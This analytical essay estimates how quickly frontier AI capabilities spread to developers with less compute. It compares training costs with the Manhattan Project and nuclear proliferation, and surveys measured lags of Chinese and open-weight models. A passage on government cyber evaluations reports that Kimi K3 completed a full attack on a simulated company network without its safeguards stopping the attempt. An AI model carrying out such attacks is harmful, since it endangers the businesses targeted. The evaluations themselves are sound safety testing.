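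Some proponents of the view that AI spreads by default look much further ahead, starting from an estimate that $10^{35}$ FLOP would be enough to train a model that writes scientific papers as well as human experts. The estimate is based on how much text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a human's. The better the model imitates human text, the more text the judge needs, just as being 90% sure that a coin is biased takes 168 tosses if it lands heads 60% of the time and more than 16,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time. Once the judge needs more than a whole paper, the model can replace the human author.

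This gives a soft upper bound, because a model could do excellent science without imitating human papers so closely, and a method that learns more from each example would need less compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* adjusts for this by taking the estimate's distance above $10^{25}$ FLOP on a logarithmic scale and multiplying it by five-sevenths, which lowers an estimate of $10^{35}$ FLOP to about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$.

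At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $10^{35}$ FLOP would cost about $160 quadrillion with current chips and methods. The proponents assume that chips can improve about 250-fold and methods 10,000-fold, for a combined factor of 2.5 million, before both reach their limits around 2040. They also price chips at $5,000 each. The table shows the cost at both limits, assuming a purchased chip runs for three years.

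| Compute needed | Renting at $2 per chip-hour | Buying chips at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{35}$ FLOP | $64 billion | $6 billion |
| $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP | $89 million | $8 million |

The proponents' prediction of a few million dollars by the end of the 2030s is therefore roughly right only if the smaller compute figure is correct and chips cost $5,000, an eighth of the $40,000 used earlier for a chip with its share of servers and networking. If the run needed the full $10^{35}$, only governments and the largest companies could afford it even in 2040. But the compute estimate is so uncertain that the true cost could also be far below the lowest figure in the table.

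### What could slow the fall

A shortage of chips, or of the memory they need, can raise prices for a while. A 50% rise in chip rents would cancel about a year and a half of hardware progress, but methods improving tenfold a year would make up for it in about two months. Shortages do more harm when a follower can't get enough chips at any price, as happened to Moonshot with Blackwell chips.

Export controls work similarly. Scharre calculated that by 2027 a developer limited to 2020 chips would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for the same training run. At the rate of algorithmic progress he used, better methods would offset this difference in 2.3 years, which fits his conclusion that such developers would stay two to three years behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, the delay would be one year.

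Secrecy could matter more, since methods account for most of the decline in cost. Pilz and colleagues and Scharre both warn that the leading companies' secrecy could slow the spread of capabilities. How much it would slow the spread depends partly on whether outsiders can invent good methods themselves.

Barnett estimated how much compute it took to invent 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, by adding up the compute for the experiments in the original papers. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. The transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which one H100 at 35% utilisation could perform in 32 hours, for $64 at $2 an hour. Its inventors didn't need a very large run to discover it, though it may save the most compute in such runs.

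Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute for training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still required many chips for short tests.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he counts only published experiments, which leaves out most failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies kept secret. The larger tests matter because many methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Without them, a university group might invent something as important as the transformer and be unable to tell it apart from ten other promising ideas.

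Developing new improvements is also getting more expensive. Among those that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5 times a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continues, a typical improvement of this kind will take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company like Moonshot could pay for many experiments of that size, but most university groups would struggle to pay for one.

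## How the cost compares with that of nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb was also very expensive at first and much cheaper later. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop one, but only the United States succeeded before the war ended. Twenty years later, a few dozen people could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so falling costs alone don't determine who gets a dangerous technology.

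### Two billion dollars, mostly for factories

By the end of 1945 the US government had spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The figure comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which presents research for *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 book edited by Stephen Schwartz.

The equivalent in today's money is uncertain. Brookings puts the cost at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then, so that is roughly $45 billion today. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by about half since 2008, which makes this estimate only about $33 billion today, even though it counts one more year of spending. A round $40 billion is good enough for most comparisons.

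Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the US atomic bomb programme cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, 1944, and about 0.75% of one year's GDP in total. The whole programme cost only as much as nine days of the American war effort.

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Many soon quit or lost their jobs, so far more people worked on it in total. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates around half a million in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Most were construction workers, and Ord cites an estimate of only 6,000 to 10,000 scientists.

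In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates from Schwartz's figures that about 80% of the project's money went on plants for producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%. Uranium for bombs was expensive because only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its tiny difference in weight, a process called enrichment. Plutonium was easier to separate, but engineers first had to make it from uranium in a nuclear reactor.

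The Americans pursued the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb at the same time because they didn't know which would work. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A country starting later could have pursued only plutonium.

Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending went on building plants and other one-off costs. By August 1945 the project had produced four bombs, including the one tested in New Mexico, at an average of about $10 billion each in today's money. That average counts the full cost of the plants against the first four bombs, although the plants could go on producing material for more. It is like counting the cost of an AI company's whole cluster against the first few models trained there.

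### Is AI cheaper than the bomb?

The table sets these sums beside the AI costs estimated earlier. The AI rows assume a US GDP of $31 trillion.

| Expense | Today's dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Kimi K3 | about $30 million | 0.0001% |
| Most expensive final training run in public estimates | about $400 million | 0.001% |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 only | about $20 billion | 0.4% |
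| Manhattan Project, total | about $40 billion | 0.75% of one year |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Largest cloud companies' capital investments in AI, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | 2.3% |

A single training run costs at most about a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did, but OpenAI's compute for one year costs more than the whole project. That compute spending is a smaller share of the economy than the project's was in 1944, because the economy has grown so much. The cloud companies' investments exceed the project's cost both in dollars and as a share of the economy, though much of that money isn't for frontier AI.

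OpenAI's row is the fairest comparison with the total for the Manhattan Project, which also included experiments, abandoned approaches and equipment that remained useful afterwards. By that standard, leading in AI costs more than inventing the bomb did. The price of a single training run is relevant to a follower that already has staff and a recipe and can rent chips. Nobody in 1945 could have rented the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in the same way.

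Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked what the US government could buy if it made a similar effort for AI. Spending 0.4% of GDP would come to about $122 billion a year. They also considered $244 billion a year, based on the 0.8% of GDP they estimate NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4%.

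With the larger budget, three years of buying chips would allow a training run of

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (244 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips improving by 30% a year. Each dollar buys $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second at first, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, and the final 2 is the gain from using 8-bit arithmetic. The result is several thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. It would be half as large if spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

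Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales and got a somewhat higher figure of about 27 million H100-equivalent chips if the government pooled most of the country's supply. These chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could find the power, but warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips and that developers need time for test runs before such a large jump in scale.

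Since then, private investment has far outgrown the budgets they considered. The cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 is almost three times the larger budget. A government could still concentrate the chips in one place, which Berg and Ho think would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. But it would no longer be adding more money than companies could raise themselves.

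### What later entrants paid

The Soviet Union was the first country to follow the United States in building a nuclear bomb, and its spies helped it avoid some expensive mistakes. For example, Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the material that slows the neutrons, and had concluded that these needed enriched uranium. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. According to Ord, they then almost immediately found the right arrangement, a lattice of separate uranium lumps. But the Soviet Union still had to build the industry to produce a bomb. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one.

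In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the secret "Nth Country Experiment" to test how far a country could get in designing such a weapon without spies. It asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb from published sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members could not give hints through their facial expressions. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the experiment.

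They could have designed a uranium bomb much sooner, but they chose a plutonium bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem. A plutonium bomb needs explosives that squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. They finished the design after about three person-years of work. Livermore later told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

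An appendix to their report estimates that a reactor and processing plants able to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run (roughly $600 million and $100 million in today's money). Hanford, the much larger wartime plutonium site, had cost about $8 billion in today's money.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design offered little protection by the 1960s, but weaker evidence that any small country could build a bomb. The physicists were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and could use Livermore's computers. Their supervisor doubted that any three physicists could have done it. Wellerstein also points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that designing a bomb is easy compared with making the fissile material, shaping the parts and assembling them without getting killed.

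Enriched uranium also became much cheaper because of the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. American engineers tried this method during the war and gave up, but small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later made it work using engineering techniques that already existed. Ord says it became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

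According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

The wartime enrichment plants cost about $16 billion in 2012 dollars, so the cost of getting started fell roughly 800-fold. This overstates the fall somewhat, because the wartime plants could eventually produce far more than one bomb's worth a year. An 800-fold fall over seven decades is about 10% a year. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, that capability would become 800 times cheaper in less than three years.

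Money was rarely the main obstacle to building a bomb, as the states that built one after the 1960s show. South Africa completed six uranium bombs before giving them up, and its government later put the program's cost at several hundred million rand, or a few hundred million dollars. North Korea, one of the world's poorer countries, tested its first bomb in 2006 with plutonium from a small reactor.

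In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed years to make the machines work, and it didn't test a bomb until 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge equipment and a bomb design to Libya, reportedly for up to $100 million. Libya had oil money and far more help than the Nth Country physicists, but it had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned its weapons programme in 2003.

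### Why only nine states have the bomb

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had done so with very modest resources. The technology had not advanced since the 1960s, while the countries' own industries had kept improving.

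Kemp's cases may make building a centrifuge plant look easier than it is, because countries that expected to fail probably never started. A country with a plant also still has to build the bomb. But Kemp makes a strong case that controls on equipment cannot keep the number of nuclear states low forever.

He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is organisational, because a state has to know how to run a research programme. Libya didn't know how, and perhaps Iraq didn't either. A poor state trying to train a frontier model could have the same problem, however cheap the chips become.

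If so many states could build a bomb, something other than ability must explain why so few have. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Kemp argues that most capable states didn't want the bomb enough. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but didn't go on to build a bomb. For many countries, building one would put valuable ties with the United States at risk, and the United States has also promised to protect some of them. Nearly all countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors check their nuclear sites. Being able to build a bomb later may also be enough for them.

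Detection also helps, since a government that gets caught early may face sanctions or an attack, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Reactors are hard to hide, but Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge plant would be extremely difficult to find. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Peter Jenkins praises the research in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but he doesn't expect one article to settle whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, which he notes American experts have argued about since 1945.

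Most of what limits demand for nuclear weapons doesn't limit demand for AI. A state that builds a language model doesn't lose allies or break a treaty, and it can use the model every day. Demand for deliberate misuse is more limited, since most people who download an open-weight model don't want to attack a hospital with it, just as most states with centrifuges don't want a bomb. But while a government can offer a state such as Sweden trade and protection in return for restraint, it has little to offer a criminal gang.

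### Know-how and complexity

Kemp's argument is about enrichment. Designing and building the weapon itself takes tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this knowledge is harder to pass on than most people assume. Their evidence is the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. If everyone stopped designing bombs and the last designers died without training successors, people who wanted a bomb again would have to reinvent part of the technology, so nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in that limited sense.

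The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated this work. As MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them solving engineering problems the physicists hadn't expected.

In the Nth Country Experiment, three people with no weapons experience designed a workable bomb, but only on paper. Much of the practical skill is needed later, to machine the plutonium and make the explosives go off at exactly the right moment, so the experiment conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's view than it seems to. Pakistan's slow progress with stolen centrifuge designs also fits their view. The evidence suggests that experience saves years and prevents failures, but that a competent and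 patient state can do without it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli go further in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in International Security. They argue that the most advanced weapons have become harder to copy over the past century, despite global trade and cyber espionage, because they are much more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships to rival Britain's within a few years. China had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, even with access to foreign technology and stolen data, because too much of the necessary knowledge was held by the many engineers and suppliers who had solved thousands of small problems together.

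Kemp and the Gillis can both be right because they are discussing different goals. A bomb of 1945 design still destroys a city, so its builder can use old technology, whereas a fighter aircraft has to beat the ones other countries have today. Matching the current frontier in AI is like building a competitive fighter. Reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability is more like building the bomb, and Kemp's history gives less reason to think that complexity will prevent it.

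People can also acquire AI capabilities by copying a trained model, a shortcut with no nuclear equivalent. Anyone with the model's files and some suitable hardware can use it without knowing how to produce one, because the model already contains much of the result of its developers' know-how.

### How far the comparison holds

Chips are the best counterpart to fissile material. They are expensive and hard to make, and outsiders can do little with a published design without them. Chip production is also more concentrated than the production of dual-use nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

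A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, and rearranging the plant won't make one from a tenth of that amount. A developer with a tenth of the usual chips can still train for longer, accept a weaker model or wait for a better method. Chips also remain usable after the training run, so their owner can rent them to someone else the next day. Selling computing time to strangers is an ordinary business, which makes it much harder to control than selling plutonium.

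Nuclear weapons and AI models differ most in the cost of making another copy. A state that has built one bomb has to produce more fissile material for the next, whereas another copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. A thief who copied the entire design archive of Los Alamos would still have needed a plant like Hanford to produce plutonium, but one who copies a model needs only enough hardware to run it.

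The two technologies are also funded differently. The American government was the only customer for the bomb and paid its full cost. When officials first sought approval for a full-scale effort, they guessed it would cost $400 million, a fifth of the eventual total, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because the project was secret, most members of Congress did not know about the overruns. AI companies can sell access to each model and use the revenue to attract investment in the next. This income supports the leaders' enormous budgets, but it also lets a follower like Moonshot pay for part of its own development.

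The largest AI developers are much easier to spot than the Manhattan Project was. A data centre that uses a gigawatt needs power lines and cooling equipment large enough for satellites to see. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its own workers, though in 1940, before it began, Soviet scientists had guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because prominent physicists had stopped publishing.

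Followers are less conspicuous. At the power use that Berg and Ho assume for H100 servers, the 20,000 chips Moonshot reportedly rented from Alibaba would draw about 28 megawatts. An observer could find a building of that size but couldn't tell from outside whether it was training a frontier model or recommending videos. Running a copied model for a few users might take only one or two servers, which use less power than Kemp's diesel generator could supply. AI work can therefore be much easier or much harder to detect than a centrifuge plant, depending on what the actor wants to do.

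### Borrowing nuclear policy

Some people want the United States to start a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this its top recommendation in November 2024. Others would rather borrow ideas from the institutions that followed the Manhattan Project.

Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to check that countries regulate large training runs. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified regulation couldn't import advanced chips. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together. These proposals rely on the assumption that frontier training will need vast amounts of compute, so that governments only have to watch five to ten very large companies.

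Critics object to different parts of these comparisons. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in a 2023 article that the nuclear governance model won't work for AI. The Federation of American Scientists warns that secrecy hid the Manhattan Project's rising cost and changes in its purpose. Work that began for fear of a German bomb continued after that reason had gone. The Congressional Research Service, writing about energy research, points out that the project had one clear goal and a government customer. AI development has neither. Ord finds the history useful but warns against using it as a map, comparing it instead to another traveller's account of a nearby land.

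Belfield says that his proposals would be much less compelling if training methods became significantly more efficient. He describes a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, above which a training run would get extra scrutiny, and expects governments to raise it over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. By the estimates used earlier, DeepSeek-V4's pretraining used about a tenth of that much compute and Kimi K3's about a fifth. Both models would have avoided the extra scrutiny unless post-training added a great deal of compute, even though K3 was only months behind the best closed models.

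The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, so nuclear inspectors don't have to keep lowering their threshold. Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today will take $10^{25}$ next year and $10^{24}$ the year after. A compute threshold meant to cover models at a fixed level of danger would have to fall just as fast, and within a few years it would apply to university groups.

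## How far behind developers with less compute are

Governments that want to act before a capability spreads need to know how much time they have. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Estimates of how far it trailed the leaders at that point range from about six weeks to eleven months, all from one article by scaling01. They differ so much because "behind" can mean several things.

### Ways to measure a lag

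Most published estimates of the lag measure the time since the leaders first reached the follower's score. Leaders release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. K3's score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which means K3 is 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 also drew a trend line through each country's best models and got a lag of 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on the timing of single releases, but they would be slow to show a real breakthrough.

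The lag is longer when measured forward, as the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above K3, in April 2026. If Moonshot keeps improving at its past rate, it will reach that level in December, 8.6 months after the announcement. If China's best models stay on their trend, they will reach it in March 2027, after 11 months. The forward lag is longer because Anthropic has been improving faster than Moonshot. A government worried about something Mythos Preview can do needs the forward-looking figure, even though it is a forecast based on a handful of models.

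All these figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score the same way Ho and colleagues' scale does. Epoch AI scores the original GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150. scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2.

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index is agent work and short coding problems, which K3 is good at. scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for overall ability.

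Even on a single index, a lag of a few months can coincide with a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), that matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

Most estimates measure the lag from a model's public release, although its developer may have had it for some time. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from internal completion would lengthen the lag if the leaders test their models for longer than followers do. scaling01 thinks this could add about a month. Outsiders rarely know the internal dates, so they can calculate the lag this way for only a few models.

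News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Such percentages shrink when a test becomes too easy. If the leader solves 98% of the problems and the follower 95%, their scores differ by about 3%, but the follower fails two and a half times as often. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found gaps between 1.4% and 6.8% in the same month, depending on the method.

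### Lags measured since 2023

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the average gap was four months and 8 points.

Comparisons between individual models are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3, so K2.6 could have been almost level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. With errors this large, a rise in the average lag from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

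Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That average lag is longer than the one for open-weight models, probably because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek-V4 matched one released five months before it.

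UK AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek-V4 did worse than a model that had not been at the frontier seven months earlier. UK AISI trusts this result less because it has few such networks, and because a model may get stuck either for lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

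Overall, UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4.

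The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found longer lags in general ability. It judged DeepSeek-V4 to be about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but lagged by only four months on cyber tasks.

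The most recent measurements are at the longer end of these ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. It also reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, lagged by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October.

| Measured by | Follower's model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 months on average |
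| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Spatial reasoning | 7 months |
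| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### How good Kimi K3 was

The day after K3's release, Axios ran an article headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It relied largely on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's text ranking, K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. It also beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected.

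K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which was the most of any open-weight model at the time. It was especially good at optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's calculations on a chip. Moonshot AI reports that when K3 was given up to 24 hours to speed up several kernels, it performed about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Sol. The company also says an early version of K3 did most of the kernel work late in the model's development.

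K3 did worse in independent tests in other fields, including FrontierMath. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on cyberattacks, with the American models' safeguards switched off (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 managed it on none. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

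K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, but UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it has access to their networks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

K3 cost nearly as much to use as Sol. It averaged $0.94 per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, compared with $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Dean Ball of OpenAI found K3 "very token hungry", and its long answers offset much of the savings from its lower price per token. He thought it matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 at coding, which agrees well with the ECI estimates.

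Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The tokens cost $11.91 with K3, $48.99 with Fable 5 and $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The same article quotes the founder of a start-up that cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by switching to a model from MiniMax. He said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

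OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is about 10 points above scaling01's estimate for K3. At its past rate of almost 14 points a year, Moonshot would reach that score about nine months after K3's release.

In late November the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the gap may come from a recent change to the index that slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach as much as nine months. In September, Mozilla estimated it at three to six months.

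### DeepSeek's R1 and Liang's 200,000 chips

The reaction to K3 resembled the one to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. About four months after OpenAI previewed o1, R1 rivalled it on several tests. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and that many people decided China had caught up. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Since R1's release, every model at the frontier of the ECI has been American.

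DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors, in remarks that leaked in July 2026, that the company needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026 for all Chinese AI companies.

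According to Tom's Hardware, one version of this chip can perform $10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, 200,000 of them could perform about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 30 times the estimate for K3's pretraining. The 16,000 that DeepSeek could get would perform about $5 \times 10^{25}$, more than twice the K3 estimate. Liang therefore seems to have in mind something far more ambitious than K3, or to be including chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. He was also explaining to investors why his company was behind, so he may have had a reason to exaggerate. Even so, his estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute no longer matters much.

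### A lag that seems too short

If compute matters so much, it is strange that followers with a tenth of it are only months behind. The earlier formula for a follower with a fixed budget can be rearranged to give the yearly efficiency gain $a$ that would explain a lag of $T$ years, when the leader has $R$ times the follower's compute:

$$a = R^{1/T}$$

For a tenfold compute gap and a lag of four months, or a third of a year, $a$ is $10^3$, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given capability would have to fall a thousandfold every year. Epoch AI's best guess is that it falls tenfold a year, and even Scher's weighted average is only 57-fold.

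The result is very sensitive to the lag. The last column of the table assumes that the follower's budget triples each year, so less of the catch-up has to come from efficiency.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag | Yearly efficiency gain needed, fixed budgets | Yearly efficiency gain needed, follower's budget triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months | 1,000 times | 330 times |
| 10 times | 7 months | 52 times | 17 times |
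| 10 times | 9 months | 22 times | 7 times |
| 16 times | 6.5 months | 170 times | 56 times |
| 16 times | 13 months | 13 times | 4 times |

Developers with less compute do increase the amount they use for training. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The estimate for the pretraining of K3, released less than six months later, is more than three times as high.

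If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the follower's budget triples, a tenfold gap gives a lag of about eight months. This is what CAISI measured for DeepSeek-V4, so the longer lags need no special explanation. To be only four months behind under the same conditions, a follower would need to start with a gap of

$$(10 \times 3)^{1/3} \approx 3.1$$

Any explanation would therefore have to show why a tenfold gap in compute has the effect of a threefold one, which is much easier than explaining a thousandfold gain every year.

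### What could make up the difference

Followers may skip some of the leaders' experiments and put more of their compute into final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would face about a fourfold gap in final-run compute if it divided its compute as MiniMax did, and an almost eightfold gap if it divided it as Z.ai did. Pretraining compute is also becoming a worse measure of total effort. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

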